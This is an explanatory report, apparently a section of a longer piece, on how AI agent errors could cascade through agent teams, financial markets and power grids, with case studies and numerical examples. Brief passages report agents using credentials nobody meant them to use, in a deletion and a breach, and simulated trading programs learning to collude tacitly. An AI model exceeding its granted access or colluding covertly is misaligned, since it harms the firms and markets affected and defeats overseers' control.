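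Other experiments show how a group of agents can limit the effect of errors. Huang and colleagues (2025) put faulty agents into small teams that wrote code, solved mathematics problems, translated and judged texts. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy, where one agent directed others that also talked to each other. It fell by 10.5% and 23.7% in a chain and a group of equals, though not necessarily in that order. The teams coped better when agents could challenge each other's results or when an extra agent reviewed the messages.

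Yubin Kim and colleagues compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). When agents worked separately and nobody checked their combined results, errors grew 17.2-fold compared with a single agent. A central coordinator limited this to 4.4-fold. Coordinated teams did about 81% better than a single agent on a financial task that was easy to divide. On tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

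Hubs therefore look dangerous in some of these experiments and protective in others, probably because they do different jobs. An error that reaches a hub reaches everyone if the hub only passes messages on. A hub that checks each result can stop the error, but a flaw in its checking affects the whole team.

Developers may be able to find the weak agent in advance. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how individual agents responded to errors in their input and used this to predict how much errors would affect the final answer. Across six team designs and ten kinds of task, the predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. All three base models came from Alibaba's Qwen family. An agent that only answers questions is also easier to measure than one that spends money.

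### What makes an agent's error spread faster?

Broad permissions matter most, because without them an agent's error stays in the text it writes. They increase R by letting each mistake reach more systems. Unused permissions also count, as do any credentials the agent can access. The deletion at PocketOS and the breach of Hugging Face both depended on keys that nobody had meant the agent to use.

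The lack of human approval mainly shortens step time. If a buyer had needed to sign the first order, the misread price would have gone no further until they did. Approving everything is unrealistic at the speed of the July incident, because spending 30 seconds on each of the 17,600 actions would have taken 147 hours. People can realistically approve only the few actions that are costly or hard to undo.

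Shared memory does more harm than a single bad message because it keeps an error available to agents that start work later. OpenAI's first message board remained after the agents that started it had finished their tasks, and a model whose training began in June could read what earlier models had left there. A wrong entry in a shared customer database can also reach later agents, and correcting the agent that wrote it doesn't correct the others that have already read it.

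The evidence about many copies of one model is less direct. OpenAI reports that a single research model drove most of the breach. Some copies refused while others went ahead, so copies don't always act alike. When they do share an error, the effects can reach one supplier at once, as with the pharmacies' orders. If ten restaurant chains used the same purchasing agent, the wholesaler could get ten orders for 6,000 tins on the same morning.

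## Could AI trading turn an error into a market crash?

An error can spread in financial markets between firms that have no dealings with each other, because all traders watch the same prices. A mistaken sale lowers the price for everyone, and some investors have rules that require them to sell when it falls.

### How one sale leads to the next

A stop-loss order sells a share automatically once its price drops to a set level. A margin call has a similar effect on investors who bought with borrowed money. Suppose a fund owns shares worth $100 million, bought with $20 million of its own money and an $80 million loan. Its lender lets it hold shares worth up to five times its own money. If the price falls by 5%, the shares are worth $95 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $15 million. It may now hold only $75 million of shares, so it has to sell $20 million, about a fifth of its holding.

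How far this sale lowers the price depends on who is willing to buy. Much of the buying in a busy market comes from intermediaries, firms that buy from one trader and soon sell to another. They limit how much they hold, so they may stop buying just when others most need to sell.

In the next example, a faulty program sells $200 million of shares by mistake, and every 1% fall in the price forces other investors to sell another $50 million. If buyers stay, each $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. If buyers withdraw, each $100 million lowers it by 1% in the first round of selling, 2% in the second, 3% in the third and 4% in the fourth. All percentages are of the starting price.

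| Round | Sales if buyers stay | Price fall | Sales if buyers withdraw | Price fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | 2% | $200 million | 2% |
| 2 | $100 million | 1% | $100 million | 2% |
| 3 | $50 million | 0.5% | $100 million | 3% |
| 4 | $25 million | 0.25% | $150 million | 6% |
| Total | $375 million | 3.75% | $550 million | 13% |

Here, the spread factor R is the size of each price fall divided by the size of the one before. If buyers stay, R is 0.5 and the total fall never exceeds 4%. Once $100 million of sales lowers the price by more than 2%, R is above 1 and the falls grow. They continue until the forced sellers have nothing left to sell, the low price attracts new buyers, or the exchange stops trading.

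### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Most of the account below comes from the official report by two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length. The Accenture price comes from CME Group, which runs the futures exchange. Times are p.m. in New York.

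| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A large investor's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls by more than 5% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
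| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-mini steadies |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at one cent |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its level before the crash |

The investor's program had a target of selling 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next was 1,800. When high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth, they raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them, so the program sold faster. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45.

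Individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Many firms' trading programs had paused automatically because the price movements were so unusual. Each firm had good reason to pause, but together the pauses removed buyers. Some of the remaining orders were placeholders at absurd prices that nobody had expected to trade at. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Exchanges later cancelled these trades.

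### What caused the crash?

The official report blamed the crash on the large sale in an already nervous market. It didn't name the seller, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) says it was widely reported to be the asset manager Waddell & Reed. The company said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market. CME Group (2010) defended the sale as genuine hedging, or protection against losses on other investments, and pointed out that it made up less than 9% of trading while it was under way.

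Many people blamed the high-frequency traders instead. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before it, using records that identified the accounts. They found that slower intermediaries changed their behaviour during the crash, while high-frequency traders still tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before they fell, as they had on the earlier days.

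The intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the program was selling 75,000. On this evidence, high-frequency traders didn't start the crash, but they couldn't absorb the selling. In LSE Business Review, the researchers add that these traders are not simply an electronic version of traditional market makers, which stand ready to trade with others.

In 2015 the US authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with orders that he planned to cancel. He pleaded guilty to market manipulation the next year. Lofchie's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* summarises a study by three professors who backed the official account and thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. Other researchers have pointed to unusually one-sided trading in the hours beforehand, and to a breakdown in the normal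 link between E-mini prices and those of a fund that follows the same index.

These explanations are partly compatible. In the numerical example, the first sale, the forced sales and the lack of buyers each make the fall larger. The detail most relevant to AI trading is the instruction to sell a share of trading volume regardless of price. An AI agent could receive an equally careless instruction, or write one for a faster program to carry out.

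### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

The new software was for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. It reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, engineers moved the counter that tracked when an order was complete and didn't retest Power Peg. On the eighth server, the setting therefore started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

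From 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The faulty server then began sending orders continuously. Senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to any system that could stop the orders.

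The engineers tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg there too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. At the average pace these positions grew, a working $2 million limit would have stopped the orders in under a second.

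Knight had released the software in stages over several days, but this didn't reveal the fault because the exchange's programme hadn't begun and the faulty server had no relevant orders to process. Undoing the change made things worse, whereas OpenAI ended ChatGPT's flattery by restoring the earlier version. Returning to an old system in an emergency is safe only if someone has kept that system in working order.

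Knight accounted for over half the trading in 37 shares whose prices moved by more than 10%, but the wider market didn't crash. This was probably in part because Knight bought some shares and sold others in similar amounts, so its errors didn't push the whole market in one direction. Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a rival in 2013. It also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of direct market access.

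Neither Knight nor the seller in 2010 was using modern AI. Their failures came from software that was allowed to trade without an effective limit, which would also be dangerous with a language model in charge. A model might recognise that it had already filled an order 10,000 times, but only if someone gave it the relevant records. Knight's faulty server lacked those records, although they were in the firm's order system.

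### One false message, many readers

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, someone who had broken into the Associated Press Twitter account posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The news agency and the White House soon denied the story, but in the meantime the S&P 500 lost about 1%, or roughly $136 billion in market value. The index recovered within about five minutes.

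Some trading firms had programs that scanned news and social media for words such as "explosion" and sold shares automatically. The programs all read the same false statement from a normally reliable source, and this common-cause failure caused prices to fall and led to further selling. Human traders sold too, and nobody has established how much each group contributed.

A language model might do better than those programs, since it can check whether other news agencies are reporting the same event. But checking takes time, and a trader who waits may sell at a lower price than competitors who don't. Newer cases suggest the problem persists. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, was followed by a brief dip in share prices. In April 2025 a false headline about a pause in US tariffs sent prices sharply up for several minutes, and many of the buyers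 were human.

### How much trading does AI do?

For years, programs have placed most orders in large stock markets without a person approving each one. Many follow fixed rules or use statistics to predict the next small price movement, and the fastest react in millionths of a second. Language models are far too slow for that and are better suited to turning news and company reports into a score or a recommendation. An older program can then trade on the score within a millisecond, so a language model could still start a rapid cascade of trades.

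The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that over half of patent applications for algorithmic trading each year since 2020 involved AI, up from 19% in 2017. It also found that funds run with AI changed their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed funds typically took more than a year. IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, found in 2025 that firms were using AI to support trading decisions, investment research and automated advice. These findings don't show how many trades AI makes on its own.

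The best recent figures on autonomy come from the Bank of England's 2026 survey, as reported in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% used agents that could act within set limits, and 22% used agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2%, or about two firms, used agents with broad autonomy. The survey covers all financial services, so an agent that answers customers' emails counts as much as one that trades bonds.

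The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, thinks the most important financial functions make only limited use of AI agents so far. In an April 2026 letter, the Bank warned that the risks were likely to increase, perhaps rapidly. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, doubts that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does.

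Regulators lack data on which models traders use. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, named correlated trading and reliance on a few suppliers among the main risks of AI.

### Do AI traders copy one another?

Traders herd when they follow others instead of their own information. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that herding is a focus of the Bank's simulations. At the Federal Reserve, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat an experiment that earlier researchers had run with finance professionals. Each trader received a private hint about an asset's value and could see what previous traders had done. The models relied on their own hints more than the professionals had, so they herded less. But by explicitly guiding the models to maximise profit,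 Hansen and Lee could get them to herd when following others was the rational choice.

The result is encouraging, but it covers only one way that traders could end up selling at the same time. In the experiment, traders received different hints. After the false Associated Press message, everybody had the same wrong information, so traders could all sell at once even if each ignored what the others were doing.

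Suppose 100 firms each have a model that misreads a certain kind of news 5% of the time and sells $10 million of shares when it does. If the errors are independent, about five firms sell after a typical report, for a total of $50 million. If all 100 use the same model and it always gives them the same answer, they all sell after one report in 20, for a total of $1 billion, and none sell after the others. Average sales per report are the same in both cases. If buyers stay in the market, as in the first example, prices would initially fall 0.5% when firms sell $50 million and 10% when they sell $1 billion.

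*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) put language models in a simulated market and instructed some to look for undervalued shares, some to follow price trends and others to act as market makers. The models kept to their instructions even when doing so lost money. A human trader who keeps losing money may abandon a bad rule, which limits the damage. The market produced sensible prices or bubbles, depending on the mix of traders. Lopez-Lira warned that models with similar instructions could react in similar ways and destabilise a market.

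The quality of the shared information also matters. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market with language models, a market maker and "noise traders", who trade without useful information. As language models replaced noise traders, the average gap between the price and the asset's true value shrank for all three model families. Because the models had accurate information, their agreement with each other corrected prices faster. Noise traders are easy to improve on, so the result doesn't show that the models would do better than professionals.

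Agreement among models does harm when their information is bad. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), a review of such research, describes a simulation in which language models that read the same misleading commentary all mispriced an asset. The more capable models acted more alike, which fits the evidence on correlated errors outside finance. Most of these experiments use groups of very similar agents. *Machine Spirits* (2026) argues that this may be why earlier studies found that language models calm markets, and that a mix of people and various models could behave differently.

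### Could they collude without being told to?

Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied programs that learn by reinforcement, trying different trades and repeating those that bring the most profit. Several such programs had inside information about an asset's value in a simulated market. A program that trades heavily on this information moves the price and leaves less profit for the others, so they all earn more if they all hold back. The programs learned to hold back without communicating or being told to cooperate.

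They did so in two ways. In some markets, the programs learned to punish heavy trading by trading heavily themselves for a while. In others, each program tried aggressive trading, lost money through bad luck and gave it up too soon. Because they all learned the same way, they all made the same mistake. A regulator looking for secret agreements would find none in either case.

Holding back doesn't cause a crash, but it made the simulated market less liquid, so each sale moved the price further. That would raise R in the first example. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, made a similar connection in November 2026. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall listed collusion, greater volatility and a threat to liquidity among the dangers of trading agents.

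Language models may differ from programs that learn only from profit. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested them in a classic type of auction in which human buyers and sellers usually settle on the competitive price. The models didn't reliably reach that price. Prices above the competitive level are a common sign of collusion, but here they could result from the models trading badly.

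All of these findings come from simulated markets, most with a single asset and few traders. They show that herding and collusion can arise but are not inevitable. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) treats flash crashes and unspoken collusion by AI traders as plausible risks, and the evidence supports little more than that. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are now running a larger test, Project Logos, in which AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets.

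### What trading halts can stop

The five-second pause on 6 May 2010 is the best evidence that a trading halt can end a cascade. The exchange's software triggered the pause because waiting stop-loss orders were about to push the E-mini down by more than six index points, or about half a percent. During the pause, traders could place and cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then held an auction to find a new price, and enough buyers had returned to stop the fall. A halt lengthens the step time, which gives buyers a chance to act before the next forced sale.

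US exchanges adopted broader rules after the crash. Trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, trading stops for the day. Each share also has price limits. For most large companies, these are 5% above and below the share's recent average price during most of the day. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

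A halt works best when the cause is temporary, such as a faulty program or a false report that someone can deny. It can't stop prices from falling when the bad news is true. US exchanges halted all trading on four days in March 2020, when the pandemic was spreading, and prices kept falling until later that month. A short halt also does little against an error that nobody recognises. If many language models misread a central bank's statement in the same way, they will still place sell orders after a five-minute halt.

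Halts can also do harm, especially if they apply on only one exchange. On 6 May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but orders moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers. CME Group found that Accenture, 3M and Procter & Gamble continued to fall there. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, made it hard to work out what the funds were worth, and some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held.

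Traders may also rush to sell before a halt begins. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt when its main share index fell by 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. Because the two levels were so close, the first halt seemed to encourage people to sell before the second. On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening. During a halt, lenders can still demand cash from investors who can't sell their shares. Those investors may have to sell something else, which spreads the fall to another market.

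A kill switch, by contrast, disconnects one faulty trader and lets everyone else keep trading. It would have suited Knight's failure better than a general halt. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the Bank is considering kill switches for AI trading. They would help less if hundreds of firms were selling for the same mistaken reason, since disconnecting them all might also remove most of the buyers.

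### Would a crash reach banks and payments?

A fall in share prices hurts a bank mainly through its loans to investors. The fund in the first example had borrowed $80 million against shares worth $100 million, so its bank would lose money only if the price fell by more than 20% before the bank could sell them. If the fund had borrowed $95 million, a fall of more than 5% would cause a loss. Hedge funds that trade government bonds often borrow a very large part of the purchase price, because the prices of those bonds usually change little.

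Recent market falls have not spread to the banks. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) describes how hedge funds that had borrowed heavily made several falls worse. Shares in AI-related companies dropped sharply after the US midterm elections in November, as investors reconsidered the cost and pace of AI investment, and some hedge funds had to sell. In South Korea, funds that promise a multiple of the market's daily return sold shares as prices fell. A fund with $100 million of investors' money that promises double the daily return holds $200 million of shares. After a 5% fall, it has $90 million of investors' money left and shares worth $190 million, so it must sell $10 million of shares to bring its holdings back to double that money.

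The committee found only limited effects on other markets in these episodes, and judged British banks to be well capitalised. It also warned that a more severe shock could lead investors to sell government bonds to cover losses on shares, and could pass losses to the banks that had lent to those investors. The November falls were about the value of AI companies, and the committee did not attribute them to AI traders.

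Payments are less exposed to a crash that lasts minutes because they run on separate systems, and buyers of US shares normally pay one business day after the trade, which leaves time to cancel obvious errors. An AI error could reach banks more directly through customers' own AI agents. If many agents read the same false report about a bank and moved their owners' savings, the bank could lose deposits faster than its staff could respond. Business Quarter reports that the committee has considered the risk of deposits moving faster, and that some financial institutions already restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts.

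Prices have recovered at very different speeds. They took about five minutes after the false message in 2013 and just over 20 minutes from the lowest point of the 2010 crash. In October 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 22.6% in one day and took almost two years to regain its earlier peak. Programs contributed then too, because many large investors used a strategy called portfolio insurance, which involved selling more as prices fell. In September 2022, British pension funds that had invested with borrowed money had to sell government bonds as bond prices fell. The selling continued for days, until the Bank of England began buying bonds.

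The crashes that reversed quickly had causes that traders could soon recognise as false or temporary, and few investors had run out of cash before prices recovered. A crash caused by an AI error could be just as brief if the error resembled the Associated Press message. It would probably last longer if many models had overvalued the same assets for months, because no one could end it with a denial and investors might have borrowed against the inflated prices.

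## Could an AI failure cause a blackout?

AI has not caused any known blackout. The best-documented danger comes from the electricity AI uses rather than the decisions it makes, because many data centres can disconnect from the grid within seconds of one another. Unlike an exchange, which can halt trading, a power grid cannot be paused while people find out what has gone wrong.

### How does a grid collapse?

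A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. Any imbalance changes the frequency, which is the number of cycles the current completes each second. The normal frequency is 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. It falls when demand exceeds supply, because the spinning generators slow down, and rises when supply exceeds demand.

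If a power station suddenly fails, the frequency at first falls at a rate of

f × P / (2 × H × S)

Here f is the normal frequency, P is the missing power and S is the total capacity of the running generators. H measures inertia as the number of seconds the generators could supply their full output from the energy in their rotation alone. If a 60 Hz grid with 50,000 megawatts (MW) of running generators and an H of four seconds loses 2,000 MW, its frequency starts to fall by 0.3 Hz per second. With half the inertia, it would fall twice as fast.

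A grid frequency too far from normal can damage generators. Protective relays, which measure frequency, voltage and current, therefore disconnect generators within fractions of a second. This protects the generators but leaves the grid with less power, so the frequency falls faster. Strain that has built up slowly can end in a sudden collapse once it reaches the relays' limits.

Voltage must also stay within limits. It tends to sag where lines carry heavy loads and rise where they carry little. Operators adjust it with reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work.

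When a line fails, its power shifts to other lines, which heat up, sag and may touch trees. A relay can also disconnect a healthy line, because heavy current at low voltage resembles a short circuit.

### An hour without alarms

On 14 August 2003, the largest blackout in North American history left up to 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario without electricity, according to the Power System Outage Task Force's *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). At 14:14, alarm software had failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, without the operators knowing.

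At 15:05 a high-voltage line sagged into a tree and went out of service. Two more lines had done the same by 15:41, although all three were carrying less than their rated load. The operators saw no alarms and discounted phone calls from neighbouring companies. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the failed server but did not check with the control room whether the alarms were working again. The regional coordinator might have noticed the danger, but its analysis software gave no usable results for most of the afternoon, partly because someone had forgotten to turn its automatic runs back on.

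At 16:06 a relay disconnected a fourth major line, which had no fault but was carrying a heavy current at low voltage. The failure then spread across the region and was over by 16:13, 68 minutes after the first of these lines disconnected. Only the last seven minutes were too fast for people to control.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to people and organisations, including those responsible for keeping trees away from the lines, rather than to the alarm software. BTW Media similarly treats the alarm failure as one of a series of failures that led to the blackout. Still, because the alarms were silent, the operators lost an hour in which they could have acted. An AI monitor that stopped detecting faults but still appeared to work could delay operators in the same way.

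### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 left operators far less time. Digital Substation reports that the first generators disconnected at 12:32 and that the cascade took about 90 seconds. The blackout cut off all electricity demand in Spain and Portugal, about 31,500 MW.

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the final report of its 49-member expert panel in March 2026. The panel found many interacting causes: oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differing practices for regulating voltage, rapid drops in output, generators disconnecting, and uneven means of stabilising the grid (ENTSO-E, 2026). Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the panel also cited the Iberian system's inability to control excessive voltage.

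In the half hour before the blackout, oscillations crossed the grid, and the steps operators took to reduce them also raised the voltage. Some generators then disconnected, including some that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. With so much supply gone, the frequency fell and the whole system collapsed.

| | August 2003 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
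| Area | Eight US states and Ontario | Mainland Spain and Portugal |
| First disturbance to collapse | 68 minutes | About 90 seconds |
| Main electrical problem | Overloaded lines and low voltage | High voltage |
| Demand lost | About 61,800 MW | About 31,500 MW |
| Time to restore power | Up to four days in parts of the US | 16 hours in Spain, 12 in Portugal |

AI caused neither blackout. FirstEnergy's alarms ran on conventional software, and AI isn't among the causes ENTSO-E lists for 2025.

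### What does AI do in control rooms?

Grid operators don't publish full lists of the AI they use, so any account of AI in control rooms in 2026 is incomplete. Forecasting is the oldest use. In the 1990s, dozens of North American utilities were already predicting demand with neural networks, which are programs that learn from past data. Britain's system operator uses a machine-learning forecast of solar power that draws on satellite images of clouds. Utilities also use image recognition to find damaged parts and overgrown trees in drone photographs.

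Advice from language models is newer. In 2025 California's grid operator planned a trial of software that reads reports of equipment outages, with people still making the decisions. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory has proposed an assistant called eGridGPT, which would test its suggestions in a simulation of the grid before an operator acted on them.

Most automatic control on the grid still follows fixed rules. AI has a larger role in running some of the equipment connected to the grid. For example, Tesla's Autobidder software forecasts prices and decides when large batteries should charge and when they should sell power.

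AI has also run simulated grids in competitions organised by the French operator RTE. In 2023 Lehna and colleagues compared an agent that had learned by trial and error with one that followed rules, and found they performed about equally well. The rule-based agent did 27% better after changes that included a preference for actions that would keep the grid stable even if it lost a line. The learning agent needed much less computing, which would be an advantage in an emergency. But success in a simulation is weak evidence of how either would cope with a broken sensor or a situation its designers had left out.

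The main international advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published with partners in the US and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance's four principles are that organisations should understand AI's particular risks, decide whether a given use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and safe ways to fail. It also advises against letting language models make safety decisions.

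The guidance is voluntary and covers all kinds of infrastructure, so each utility has to decide what counts as a safe failure on its own grid. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), one of the partners, also expects AI to bring benefits such as better decisions and lower costs. The 2003 blackout supports that view, since a tool that detected the missing alarms could have given FirstEnergy's operators most of an hour to respond.

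### If many operators share a bad forecast

In an invented example, ten neighbouring operators each forecast demand with a typical error (standard deviation) of 300 MW, and together they keep 2,000 MW of power stations in reserve. If their errors are independent, the typical regional error is 300 × √10, or about 950 MW, and the reserve is too small just under 2% of the time. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same error everywhere, the typical regional error is 3,000 MW, and the reserve is too small about 25% of the time.

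If an AI system forecasts electricity demand wrongly, a blackout is still unlikely. The error usually shows over minutes or hours as demand drifts from the forecast, and operators can start more power stations or pay large customers to stop using electricity. In February 2008, wind power in Texas fell while demand was rising faster than expected. The grid operator called on industrial customers who had agreed to such cuts, and they reduced demand by about 1,100 MW within ten minutes, while other customers kept their power.

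Shared advice could do more harm when the grid is already short of power. Suppose an AI assistant tells each of five operators to import 500 MW from the same neighbour, which has only 1,000 MW to spare. Each plan would work alone, but together they require 1,500 MW more than the neighbour can supply. An operator who phoned the neighbour would learn of the shortfall, if there was time to call.

A control room that gets its forecasts from a cloud service depends on data centres that need power from the grid. If the service stops during a power emergency, the operators lose the forecast when they most need it. A simpler forecast run on a local computer would remove much of that risk.

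### If AI controls equipment directly

Direct control leaves less time. Suppose one company's AI manages 200,000 home batteries, each of which can supply or take in 5 kilowatts. They are supplying 1,000 MW on a winter evening when the software misreads a price and switches them all to charging. The grid loses 1,000 MW of supply and gains 1,000 MW of demand, a swing of 2,000 MW. In the earlier example, a swing of that size made the frequency fall by 0.3 Hz a second.

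A backup that takes over when the AI stops responding wouldn't help here. It would be safer to give each battery a simple rule that stops it from charging when the grid's frequency is low, whatever command the AI sends. Spreading the change over ten minutes would also help, since the grid would have to absorb only 200 MW a minute.

No transmission operator appears to have publicly let a language model make such decisions. The risk is greater among companies that manage batteries, car chargers and heating, because the same software may control thousands of devices that are each too small to concern a grid operator.

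### Data centres that leave together

Data centres have already disturbed the grid without any fault in their AI. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, as it does after brief faults. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* records six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. In response, data centres using about 1,500 MW switched to their own backup power.

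Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 separate points where demand dropped, by between 2 and 85 MW each, so no single site was responsible. They had all reacted to the same voltage dips, which makes this a common-cause failure.

Data centres have batteries or other backup supplies that take over when the voltage drops. Many data centres return to the grid automatically, but some stay on backup until a person switches them back. In Virginia, some also had controls that counted the voltage dips and switched to backup after several in quick succession. The repeated attempts to restore the line set off those controls, and about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at once and did not return for hours, even though the grid's equipment and the data centres' controls had each worked as designed.

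The grid suddenly had too much power. The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to return to normal. The voltage rose as much as 7% above normal, and operators had to bring it down. The disturbance did no serious harm, but the usual contingency analysis would have missed it. NERC pointed out that planners had prepared for losing large power stations rather than this much demand.

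### A second wave

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when part of a high-voltage line in northern Virginia came loose, apparently because of wrongly tightened bolts. According to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected first. This raised the voltage, and a second group using 1,099 MW then disconnected.

The preliminary timeline in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts the second wave of load transfers 67 seconds after the first. The total load transferred was about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two waves. The grid frequency reached 60.092 Hz. PJM brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour.

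In 2024 all the data centres reacted to the same voltage dips, but in 2026 the first ones to drop off the grid caused others to follow. The first wave removed 2,970 MW of demand and the second removed 1,099 MW, so the spread factor R for that step, counted in megawatts rather than systems, was about 0.37. If each wave had caused another in the same proportion, the total would have reached about 4,700 MW before the cascade died out. Automatic equipment and operators lowered the voltage, and no third wave followed. R could exceed 1 with more data centres in one area or less equipment to control the voltage.

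High voltage can also disconnect power stations, as it did in Spain. The grid would then go from too much power to too little, while the data centres were still running on their own generators.

Data centres are also a danger when they reconnect. If 3,800 MW of demand returns evenly over 30 minutes, power stations have to increase their output by about 127 MW a minute, or 30 times as fast if it all returns in one minute. NERC reported no serious trouble with reconnection in 2024 but warned that uncontrolled reconnection could cause problems.

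### Could an AI fault make them leave?

A fault in an AI system could also cut demand suddenly. When thousands of chips train one model, they often calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. If the training program crashes, most of that demand disappears at once. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes sudden reductions and significant oscillations in demand that happen within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

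The Virginia events roughly indicate how large such a fault would have to be. The frequency rose by about 0.03 Hz for every 1,000 MW of demand lost in 2024, and by 0.02 Hz in 2026. A crash that cut demand by 500 MW would therefore barely change the frequency of the huge eastern US grid, though it could disturb the voltage nearby. Smaller grids can safely lose less demand. In simulations by ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, a sudden loss of more than about 2,600 MW of demand could push the frequency beyond safe limits.

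An outage at one AI company would probably have that effect only if it idled several large data centres at once. This is less likely than another voltage dip, which affects every data centre in the area, whoever owns it. Both become more serious as computing demand grows. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030 (PJM, 2026). The July event involved demand equal to about 38% of today's total, and the same share of 40,000 MW would be about 15,000 MW.

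### What do the new rules require?

NERC has analysed many such losses since 2022, and planning studies had not predicted them, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). In September 2025 NERC sent grid companies a list of recommended practices. The companies' replies showed that they generally lacked adequate ways to deal with the risk.

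NERC followed this in May 2026 with *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert with seven "essential actions". Grid companies should, for example, collect data on how each data centre reacts to faults, add the loss of many data centres at once to their contingency studies, and test new sites before they start up. They should also install recorders that capture disturbances and make sure control rooms can reach the data centres' staff. Companies had to reply to the alert, but NERC can't penalise them for ignoring the actions.

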